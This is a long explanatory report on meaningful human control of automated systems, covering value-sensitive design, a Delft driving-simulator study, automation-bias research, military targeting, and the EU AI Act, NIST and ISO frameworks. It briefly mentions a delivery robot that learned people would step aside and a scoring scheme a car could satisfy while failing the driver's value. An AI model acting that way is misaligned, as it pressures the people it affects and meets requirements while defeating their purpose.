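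A team that follows the standard describes the system and its surroundings, then collects and ranks the values of the people the system will affect. It derives requirements from those values and treats threats to them as risks to design against. The team records these decisions in a *value register*, and a separate process, which Spiekermann calls transparency management, runs alongside the others. If the values turn out differently than planned, the team revises the design. For our car, the register would show that the 60 seconds was there for the sake of the driver's time, so that nobody later mistakes it for a safety rule.

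The process uses moral philosophy to prompt people for values. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) studied this technique empirically and concluded that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on a technology, and that designers should use several. This is plausible in the case of the car. A question about consequences will probably lead somebody to mention the queue behind it. A question about duties is more likely to bring up the solid line, and a question about character might lead someone to ask what sort of drivers we become if our cars push past cyclists for us.

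Most of the evidence for the standard consists of success stories. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* is an interview with an employee of msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy that applied the standard to an education technology project. WU Vienna, where Spiekermann works, reports in *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* that BMW and UNICEF tested the standard successfully, and that a related UNICEF project for young people in Africa won an award in 2023. These accounts, which come from the standard's publisher and a university that teaches it, show that organisations can follow the process, but not that the products turned out better than they would have otherwise. Testing that would require two teams to build the same system, one with the standard and one without, and nobody seems to have done this.

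Designers can also infer people's values from what they do and say. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) describes a method that uses people's choices and their written reasons for them, with a language-processing program to classify the values behind the reasons. The method includes the reasons in response to the earlier result that choices alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. It also allows partial orderings, in which a person need not rank every value above or below every other, so it could represent the patient who cannot rank comfort against privacy.

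Written reasons would help a designer distinguish people who make the same choice for different reasons, like the two patients who wanted their care robot to leave the room. But people may write reasons that sound respectable instead of their real ones, and even a program that identified their values perfectly would not settle whose values should prevail.

### Requirements for the people as well as the car

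So far the requirements concern what the car does. For the car to be under meaningful human control, there must also be requirements for the people around it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties in *Meaningful human control*, the 2021 paper on developing AI systems:

1. the system has an explicit moral operational design domain and stays inside it;
2. the people and the machine have compatible representations of each other, the task and the situation;
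3. people have the ability and authority to control the system that their responsibility calls for;
4. explicit links connect what the machine does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The domain of our car has technical limits, such as needing enough light to detect a bicycle. Its moral limits might exclude a street where children cycle to school, even if the car could detect every child. Designers can enforce some limits with software. In aircraft, *flight envelope protection* stops pilots from taking the plane outside safe boundaries, and similar software could prevent a car from passing within 1.5 metres of a cyclist, whatever its driver did. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that moral boundaries will remain blurred, because people disagree and much of what matters is hard to quantify. They want people, not the machine, to decide when to depart from those boundaries.

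The driver's and the car's representations are compatible if they match on who is doing what. If the driver thinks the car is watching the cyclist, but the car has handed that task to him, nobody is watching her. Designers also have to decide what the car should represent about other people. On a straight road, the car may need only the cyclist's position and speed to pass her safely. Near a junction, it may also need to recognise that she is looking over her shoulder and is about to turn.

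For responsibility, the paper adopts a rule from research on human-machine cooperation. A person's authority should not exceed her ability, and her responsibility should not exceed her authority. The driver has the authority to brake at any time. But if the car warns him one second before it reaches the cyclist, he lacks the ability to use that authority, and it would be unfair to hold him responsible. Researchers have to measure whether drivers have the ability in practice.

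The case of the ignored test engineer revealed a gap in the tracing condition, which this property closes. Under this property, she cannot bear the responsibility because she had no authority to fix the fault. The managers had that authority, and it was their job to acquire the ability by listening to her.

The explicit links should make anyone who takes a morally important decision about the car aware at the time that she is responsible for it. If the car passes a cyclist too closely, they should also let investigators trace this back to the decisions that led to it. The paper recommends values hierarchies for this purpose. An investigator could go from the car's log to the 1.5 metre requirement, then to the norm, and then to the person who decided that 1.5 metres was enough.

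Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues brainstormed the properties from the tracking and tracing conditions and illustrated them with an automated car and a hiring program, but did not test them on a working system. They consider the properties necessary but not sufficient, and say that how much of each is enough depends on the case. The explicit links are the hardest to defend as necessary. An inventor who builds a robot alone, understands it completely and expects to answer for it seems to meet the tracing condition without keeping any records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that their links may be more demanding than the original condition, but justify them because other people must be able to inspect the tracing. That is a good reason to require the links from a car manufacturer with thousands of employees, but a weaker reason to require them from the inventor.

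Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, offers a longer list of nine principles. He derived them from research on defence, automated driving and healthcare, and from five related approaches, including value-sensitive design. He consulted six experts about which approaches to include. Several principles restate ideas already in the theory, such as tracking, tracing and the distinction between proximal and distal influences. Under others, designers should involve a broad range of stakeholders, make the division of work between person and machine clear, and consider the whole system, not only the device. He also recommends redundancy, such as a remote supervisor who can step in if the car and its driver both fail, which he notes is new to the theory.

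The principle about updating is the most useful addition for our car, because requirements go out of date. In *distal* updating, people outside the car decide to change it, for example when the manufacturer drops the 60 seconds after complaints. In *proximal* updating, the driver or the software learns from experience. Calvert treats both as ways to improve control, but learning can also make it worse, as it did for the delivery robot that learned people would step aside. The software's updates to itself therefore need checking against the original values.

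Calvert illustrates his framework with programs that help doctors diagnose patients, but does not test it in a hospital. He says the tracking condition is harder to capture in the framework than the tracing condition, because designers have to define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system. The values hierarchy deals with that task, so a designer would probably want to use it alongside Calvert's framework.

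### Meeting every requirement and failing the value

Designers lose something at each step down the hierarchy. When they turn the cyclist's safety into a norm about room, they leave out other ways a car can endanger her, such as startling her with its horn. When they turn the norm into 1.5 metres, they lose the context of speed. The official advice is to leave more room at higher speeds, but it does not specify how much more, and a designer who copies only the number will build a car that leaves 1.5 metres even at 60 mph. When they test the number, they have to decide which distance to measure, because a car that keeps 1.5 metres from the middle of the bicycle may be much closer to her elbow.

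The equations in the Delft simulation contain a subtler example. The driver's score falls only while the car is close behind the cyclist, because the researchers were modelling his frustration at being stuck there. If the car dropped back beyond the set distance and matched her speed, his score would stay at 1, although he would arrive just as late. The cyclist's score would also be perfect because nobody was close to her, and so would the policymaker's because the car had not crossed the line. Other parts of the software might prevent the car from doing this. Dropping back and waiting is a good way to deal with a cyclist doing 12 mph on a British road, but the scores would show full satisfaction for everyone even though the driver had lost 90 seconds.

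The same thing can happen to values other than safety. The IoF2020 guide suggests that a system meant to support its users' autonomy should always show them the available options, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. A program that showed a farmer 40 options, each with a page of text, would fully meet this requirement, but the farmer would probably give up and accept the default.

Adding requirements, such as a larger gap at higher speeds or a limit on the number of options, will help with failures that somebody has noticed, but not with the others. Testing the car against its requirements will not reveal those, because the tests contain the same omissions. Designers need evidence of whether the car respects the value that does not depend on the requirement. They could ask cyclists how safe they felt when the car passed them, or count how often cyclists swerved. If many were frightened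 at 1.5 metres, then 1.5 metres is not enough room on those roads, and someone must have the authority to change the number or keep the car off them.

Such evidence would not correct a bad choice of values at the top of the hierarchy. A company that cared only about fast journeys could write a clear hierarchy from speed down to a gap of 30 centimetres, and keep excellent records of who approved it. The cyclist's lawyer could at least use those records to find out whom to ask about the gap.

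## Do the people in charge have control in practice?

A driver may have the authority to brake and still react too late, so it takes experiments to find out how much control she has. Few experiments have set out to measure meaningful human control. In one, researchers at Delft University of Technology compared what people did in a driving simulator with how much control they felt they had (*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, released May 2026).

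### Two ways to share a steering wheel

The researchers recruited 24 of the university's students and staff, aged 23 to 36. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way rural road, and participants had no pedals. They had to overtake slower traffic by moving into the opposite lane and returning before oncoming vehicles reached them.

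A simple program steered the car along a prerecorded path, and the driver could correct it in two ways. Under *haptic shared control*, she and the program turned the wheel together, so she could feel where it was steering and push against it. Under *traded control*, the program stopped steering as soon as the force she applied passed a small threshold, and gradually took over again after she had eased off for more than a second. Each driver drove once by hand and then eight times with the program, four times in each mode, in random order.

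At some point on every automated drive, the program steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him, and the car would hit him unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told everyone that the automation might cause collisions and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

The simulator recorded how quickly drivers reacted to this failure, how close in time they came to hitting the motorcyclist, how hard they turned the wheel and how often they took over. It also recorded how strongly their steering opposed the program's, how often they reversed direction, how smooth the drive was, how far the car strayed from the programmed path and how long it spent in the opposite lane. The researchers made predictions about every measure except time in the opposite lane. The table gives the differences between the modes in standard deviations, which measure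 how much the drives typically varied.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | 1.33 faster |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 longer |
| Hardest push on the wheel | 0.57 gentler |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 higher |
| Opposed steering, reversals, smoothness, distance from the path | No clear difference |

Shared control seems to have kept drivers more ready to act. Part of the large difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. In one mode, they counted a driver as having reacted at the first opposing force, but in the other, only when the program released control. They also counted takeovers differently. Time to collision does not have this problem, and it shows a smaller advantage for shared control.

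### Feeling in control

After each automated drive, people rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for systems under meaningful human control: the driver had sufficient control, the car understood her intentions, she understood its behaviour, they were working together, and she felt responsible. The other two were about safety and trust.

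The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and what drivers did, and the data supported one of them. The more drivers' steering opposed the program's, the less they felt that the car understood them (a slope of −0.34). Thirteen links did not appear, though a study of 24 people could easily miss weak ones. The remaining link was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, as drivers reported more control on drives where they reacted more slowly (a slope of 0.24).

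One explanation is that people who feel in control may become complacent and react late, but this doesn't explain why shared control had both higher ratings for control and faster reactions. The researchers also suggest that someone who reacts late has to make a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. If so, a driver could rate her control highly because she had just swerved to avoid a motorcyclist.

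Drivers' ratings of how well they felt understood are also an unreliable guide. The program followed a fixed path and never adapted to anyone, so it could not have understood any driver's intentions. People can feel that a car tracks their reasons when it just happens to push the wheel the way they wanted.

Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes, with no significant difference. Some said they felt less responsible on dull, straight stretches or when the wheel forced them into a move. But the researchers conclude that telling drivers they were responsible was enough to make them accept responsibility, even though the system's limitations might have kept them from doing what was expected. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers aware of their responsibility with a single sentence in the manual, without giving them any more control.

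The experiment provides less evidence about how well people stay alert, because drivers faced eight failures in about 14 minutes of automated driving and knew that failures were coming. Someone who supervises a good automated car might go months without a failure.

### Why supervisors miss mistakes

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake that come from automation bias, or trusting a machine too much. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow its bad advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. A supervisor with other work to do will tend to watch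 a machine less closely if it is usually right.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people check a machine's suggestions. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure presented as extracted by an AI. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. They scored the workers' answers on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

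Participants judged 66% to 68% of these suggestions correctly. They would have scored 43% by accepting everything, so supervision helped in this experiment. But the benefit depends heavily on how bad the suggestions were, since rejecting everything would have scored 57%. Participants caught 82% of the errors that consisted of a mistyped or invented number, but only 31% of those they could not recognise without understanding the rules for what to count. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference. Among participants who had answered an earlier survey, those with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

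Supervision can also make a good system worse. Suppose a program is right 95 times out of 100, and its supervisor corrects all five errors but wrongly overrules one in ten of the correct answers. About 90 of the 100 final answers will then be right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, a warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to them, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

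*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, and could change each answer after seeing a program's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the program was right on about 87.5% (168 of 192) of the questions for which the paper's figures allow a calculation, so the physicians would probably have done better by always accepting its answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials in which doctors working with a language model also did not reliably beat the model alone.

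The most worrying cases were the 48 in which a physician was right at first and the program was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the program's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and a physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, the citations, which are supposed to help people check the program, seem to have made some of its wrong answers more persuasive.

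A low rate of people adopting a program's wrong answers is only partly reassuring when it is measured across all observations, because it will be low for any program that is rarely wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the developers' own trial of a program for lung pathology, pathologists were led into error by adopting a wrong answer in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. The physicians in the dermatology study gave up a correct answer for the program's wrong one in 2% of decisions (17 of 736), but this was 35% of the cases in which they could have made that mistake.

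The severity of automation bias also depends on who is supervising. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own work than among online workers judging things they had no stake in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A hospital therefore cannot use results from online workers to predict how its radiologists will behave.

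### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. This is usually the person nearest to the failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming this person similarly protects the system and the people who built it.

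In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction, says that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the user to deal with the rest. He says that in many crashes of partly automated cars, drivers could not realistically have intervened in time. Yet in simulation studies at Delft, people still held the driver responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable, and a jury might do the same.

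The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The operator of Uber's test car was the nearest person, and prosecutors charged her. If she had been watching the road and relying on the car's warning, which came too late to help, she would be a clear example. But she was looking down, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have acted in time.

Whether the operator could have prevented the crash also depends on the period we consider. Looking up at one moment is easy, but watching a car alone for hours when it nearly always drives well is hard for anyone. Uber made it harder by removing the second crew member. The company had therefore accepted a foreseeable risk that someone in her seat would stop paying attention. This doesn't excuse her for looking at her phone, which is different from letting her mind wander, but she can be partly to blame and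 still have taken some of the blame that belonged to the people who designed her job.

Van Diggelen and colleagues say that human control in military teams is meaningful only if a person has enough time to become aware of the context and to decide. An officer who has to approve a long list of targets may not have enough time for either.

### Seconds per target

Israel's army has used a program called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

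The army denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that decisions took seconds were probably incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had accepted.

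These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the army described what its rules required, while the officers gave their own account of what they did. An organisation's rules are weak evidence of how its members behave under pressure. The time an officer takes is not decisive either. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a conclusion that other analysts spent a day reaching, but an officer who checks only that the target is a man cannot discover that the man is a civilian, however long he takes. To judge whether his approval meant anything, we would need to know what he saw besides the recommendation, how many recommendations he rejected and what happened to him when he did.

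If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision came before the officer's approval. Suppose a commander accepts a level of confidence at which one recommendation in ten is wrong. An officer with a few seconds per target can do little about those errors, so the commander should bear most of the responsibility for them. The officer's approval may still matter legally, but it could also hide who made the decision.

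### Green's objection and a reply

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that this problem is common in civilian government too. It surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Second, as a result, the policies make flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let the agencies and companies behind them avoid accountability. For example, a welfare office could answer criticism of a program that wrongly cuts off benefits by saying that a caseworker always makes the final decision, when it might otherwise have had to defend the program itself.

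Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that people often fail to notice errors, that supervisors can introduce errors of their own, and that bad arrangements create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they think organisations can design oversight better. An organisation must explicitly give someone the job, with suitable training and enough time, and that person must be able both to recognise a problem and to act on it.

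Gaube and colleagues also divide the work of oversight between several people. For a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist would check individual results, developers would look for a gradual decline in accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer could order them to retrain the program. This seems right, because a radiologist who sees one scan at a time is very unlikely to notice that the program has become slightly worse since last year. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a person's presence alone would not count. Their paper offers a framework and worked examples, but it doesn't test whether organisations that follow the framework do better.

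The evidence for the individual repairs is mixed. Evidence in favour of training comes from Kahn and colleagues, who compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age. Both groups had a few seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. When that advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and attitudes to AI.

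This difference is large, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets may have been more careful before their training, and they also knew more about AI. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

Better interfaces can help, but adding explanations is a doubtful way to improve them. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, reported in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The dermatology study suggests a similar problem with citations. Shared control of a steering wheel looks more promising, perhaps because people keep doing part of the task. This approach suits steering a car better than checking a diagnosis, although a hospital could ask doctors to record their own opinion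 before they see the program's.

Good oversight requires more time and authority, but nothing here shows that they are sufficient. The physicians in the dermatology study were free to reject any of the system's answers, and many still gave up correct answers of their own.

Green and his critics disagree less about these facts than about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. He wants agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it to justify an algorithm. That demand is reasonable and compatible with everything Gaube and colleagues recommend. But an agency should not remove the supervisor just because it cannot show that she helps. If the program is bad, removing her could make things worse, and it may be better to stop using the program.

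### Which parts of the conditions researchers have measured

Most of these experiments measure whether people catch a machine's mistakes, which is only part of meaningful human control. The rest of the evidence is patchy.

| Part of the conditions | Measured so far | Not measured in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the facts | How often programs are wrong, and how often people notice | Rare failures after months of normal use |
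| Tracking moral reasons | Whether drivers felt that the car understood them | Whether the car responded to the reasons of everyone affected |
| Understanding the system | Whether drivers thought they understood it | Whether they were right |
| Awareness of responsibility | Drivers' ratings | The awareness of designers and managers |
| A link back to a responsible person | Nothing in the driving experiment | Whether an investigator could find that person |

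The gap in the second row is the most serious for the tracking condition. The Delft researchers asked only about the driver's experience, but the motorcyclist had the strongest reason for the car to change course. A test of tracking would vary such reasons and check whether the car's behaviour changed with them. *CARE-Drive* proposes such a test, but it covers only a model's driving decisions, not the whole arrangement of driver, car and manufacturer.

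The Delft researchers mention a study by Verhagen and colleagues that used objective measures to assess control over robots in a firefighting game. It covered the tracing condition but not the tracking condition. The driving experiment covered one half of the link between a car and a responsible person, namely whether the driver knew she was responsible. The researchers thought the other half, whether others could trace responsibility to someone, was too difficult to measure in a simulator.

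A manufacturer could measure control in practice by giving investigators the log of a simulated crash and asking them to find the person who approved the setting that caused it. The manufacturer would record whether they found her, how long it took, and whether she knew she would have to answer for the setting.

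## What do responsible AI frameworks and laws require?

The main laws and frameworks for AI all deal with human control in some way, but none requires a manufacturer to test whether investigators could find the person who approved a setting. We can ask four questions about each. Must the system respond to moral reasons? Must a person be answerable for it? Which values or norms does the text name? Must anyone prove that the system meets the requirements?

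Six texts cover most of the range of these frameworks and laws. The European Union's AI Act is a law, and its Article 14 covers human oversight. Three others are voluntary: guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, a risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for organisations that develop or use AI. The other two concern weapons. Directive 3000.09 binds the US military, and government experts adopted a non-binding report in Geneva in September 2026.

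| Text | Response to moral reasons | Answerable person | Named values or norms | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Not directly | A trained overseer, who need not answer for harm | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Assessment before sale, often by the provider |
| EU guidelines | Developers must justify trade-offs between values | Whoever decides the trade-off | Four principles, seven requirements | Self-assessment |
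| NIST framework | No | Executives | Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | Recommended measurements |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | People in assigned roles | Mostly the organisation's choice | Optional outside audit |
| Directive 3000.09 | As far as the law of war requires | Commanders and approving officials | Law of war, rules of engagement | Realistic tests, senior review |
| Geneva report | As far as the law of war requires | People, never machines | Law of war | Each state's own legal review |

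### Article 14, duty by duty

The AI Act puts most of its duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14, which sets one of these duties, is not yet binding. Under a 2026 amendment, the high-risk rules start in December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as hiring, education and welfare benefits, and in August 2028 for systems in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

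The Act largely leaves vehicles and aircraft to their own safety laws. It only requires the European Commission to take duties such as Article 14 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. So the car behind the cyclist does not have to comply with Article 14 itself, although a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans normally does.

The first three paragraphs of Article 14 require the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, such as a hospital, to carry out.

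According to the second paragraph, oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The radiologist's role is therefore to catch errors that good data and testing did not remove. Those errors may well be the hardest to notice, which is one reason to take seriously Green's objection that oversight rules require people to do something they cannot do.

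The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the system's output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

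The duty about understanding covers roughly the first half of the tracing condition. Article 14 does not mention hidden settings, like the figure of 0.55 that decided which treatment a medical program ranked first. But if a slight change in one number reverses a recommendation, that seems to be a limitation the doctor needs to know about.

The duty about automation bias requires only awareness, so a provider could try to meet it with a warning in the manual. There is little reason to think a warning would reduce the bias much, since even bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect in the greenhouse gas experiment.

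Interpretation tools can also backfire, as the citations seem to have done in the dermatology study. A provider should therefore test whether its explanations help people catch errors, but Article 14 does not explicitly require this.

The power to override an output depends heavily on the deployer. If a hospital makes radiologists write a justification only when they reject the program's answer, they will probably reject fewer answers, including fewer wrong ones.

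A doctor can safely stop a diagnostic program by closing it. It is harder to safely stop a care robot that is lowering a patient into a bath. If the robot freezes, she may be stuck in cold water, and if it lets go, she may drown. Its designers have to work out what a safe state is for each part of the task.

The fifth paragraph is stricter and applies only to remote biometric identification, for example a program that looks for a suspect's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for police and border authorities, the organisations most likely to use such programs, if they consider it disproportionate. The second check also adds less protection if both people see the same blurred image and suggested name.

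### What the rest of the Act adds

Article 14 makes oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign it to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement is close to the rule that no one should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. It would prohibit some of the worst arrangements, such as a hospital putting an untrained receptionist in charge of the brain scan program.

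Neither article requires the overseer to know that others may hold her responsible, which is the second half of the tracing condition. The Act's fines fall mainly on organisations, and can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties. It may be good that the Act does not make the overseer liable for everything she misses, because people easily blame whoever is nearest to a failure. But a company can pay a fine without any particular person having to explain what went wrong. Providers do have to record which managers and staff are responsible for what, and investigators could start from those records.

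The Act treats values mostly as things to protect from risk, and no article requires a system's behaviour to vary with moral reasons. A provider has to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Public bodies and some other deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. For example, a welfare office that wants to use a program that decides who gets benefits would have to consider who might wrongly lose them. It could still conclude that the risk was acceptable without asking the people who would bear it.

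The requirements are weakest on proof of compliance. For most systems in the listed areas, the provider checks its own compliance, while an independent body checks most of the medical devices. Much will depend on how regulators interpret the word "effectively" in Article 14. A strict reading would require providers to show that overseers actually catch the system's errors, which is roughly what Green demands, while a loose one might require only a stop button and a training course.

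The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and to a hospital, only the hospital's version has to comply. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force, but international law has no specific rules about autonomous weapons.

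### Three voluntary frameworks and one robot

Suppose the company that makes the grocery robot wants to know whether the robot may stop in front of a wheelchair user and make her turn round. The three voluntary frameworks would give the company quite different kinds of help.

The EU expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) come closest to addressing the question. They name four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derive seven requirements from them, including human oversight and accountability. When values conflict, developers should identify the conflict, acknowledge the trade-off openly and evaluate the risk to those principles. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. Whoever decides must be accountable for the decision and keep reviewing it. Under these guidelines,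 the robot's maker would have to weigh the customer's faster delivery against the wheelchair user's access, and a specific person would have to justify the decision.

The guidelines also add a role to "in the loop" and "on the loop". A *human in command* oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and can decide when and how to use it, or not to use it at all. A city official who can suspend the robots on narrow streets has this role even if she never sees a camera feed. The guidelines recommend more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight. This is sensible, but the guidelines don't specify how much more testing is needed to make up for a given reduction in oversight. In 2020, the group turned its draft questions for developers into a final list that companies can voluntarily use to assess their own systems.

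NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. An organisation *governs* by setting policies and roles, *maps* the context and the people affected, *measures* the risks and *manages* them. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness, and recommends that executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. It also recommends that people be able to override or switch off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use.

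But the framework is designed to let organizations decide how much risk to tolerate. The robot's maker could map wheelchair users as an affected group, measure how often they had to turn round, and decide that 40 times a day was tolerable. This flexibility suits a framework meant for every industry, but it also means that following the framework is almost no evidence that a system tracks the right reasons.

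The framework's list of concerns can also change. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. If a company takes its values from a public framework, those values may change when the government does.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for running an organisation that requires top management to adopt an AI policy, assign roles, assess how systems affect individuals and society, and correct problems. An organisation may leave out some of the controls listed in an appendix if it justifies the omission. Unlike the guidelines or NIST's framework, the standard allows an outside auditor to certify compliance. The auditor examines the management system rather than each product, so she could confirm that the robot's maker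 had assessed the effects on wheelchair users and followed its own procedure, even if it then kept the rule that made them turn round.

A company could use the guidelines to decide what needs justifying, NIST's functions to organise the measurements and an ISO audit to check that people did the work. It would still need something like IEEE 7000 to turn the value of access into a requirement about when the robot backs up.

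### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The US Department of Defense issued directive 3000.09 in 2012, and its current version dates from January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban these weapons. A 2018 US government paper explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

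Judgment in this sense means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Nobody has to steer the weapon or approve each shot, so an officer could exercise this judgment entirely before launch. The directive is therefore much closer to Wood's view than to Asaro's, and it leaves the hard question of what counts as "appropriate" to whoever applies it.

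The directive does, however, require stronger proof than the civilian texts. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. A weapon that changes, for example by learning from new data, needs testing again. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them.

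These tests would catch some failures of the tracking condition. A weapon that cannot tell an ambulance from an armoured car in fog should fail a realistic test in fog. The senior reviewers are also well placed to satisfy the tracing condition, because they have seen the evidence and signed the approval. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when people are most likely to deploy a weapon too early.

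The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress when it grants a waiver, but doesn't change the standard for human judgment. Earlier acts require it to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These requirements inform Congress of decisions that officials previously made among themselves. They don't cover software that only recommends targets, because the directive applies only to weapon systems.

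### Oversight by institutions

The directive relies on commanders, testers and senior officials, but it doesn't set out how the public's values should reach them. Verdiesen, whose research was supported by the Royal Netherlands Army, tries to fill this gap with a framework for *comprehensive human oversight*.

She thinks meaningful human control is not enough to minimise unintended consequences, for three reasons. Different fields define control differently, so the phrase causes confusion. Engineers and soldiers usually understand control as the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody has once a weapon can no longer be recalled. And the literature on autonomous weapons offers no consistent, usable concept.

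The second reason does not apply to the tracking and tracing account, which is meant for cases where nobody can intervene. (Santoni de Sio was one of the thesis's supervisors.) The first and third are fair complaints, but "oversight" is hardly a clearer word. A better argument for the framework is that many discussions of control consider one operator and one machine and leave out the institutions around them.

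The framework has three layers. The technical layer concerns the machine itself, for example how it corrects its course when a sensor reading changes. The sociotechnical layer concerns the people who work with the machine, including their training and procedures. The governance layer concerns the institutions that set the rules and hold people to account. Armies already have many controls in the sociotechnical layer, such as rules of engagement and limits on where and for how long a mission may run. Armies use these controls mostly to check whether a mission is going to plan, and the controls are less suited to checking whether the plan respects the values of the society that sent the army.

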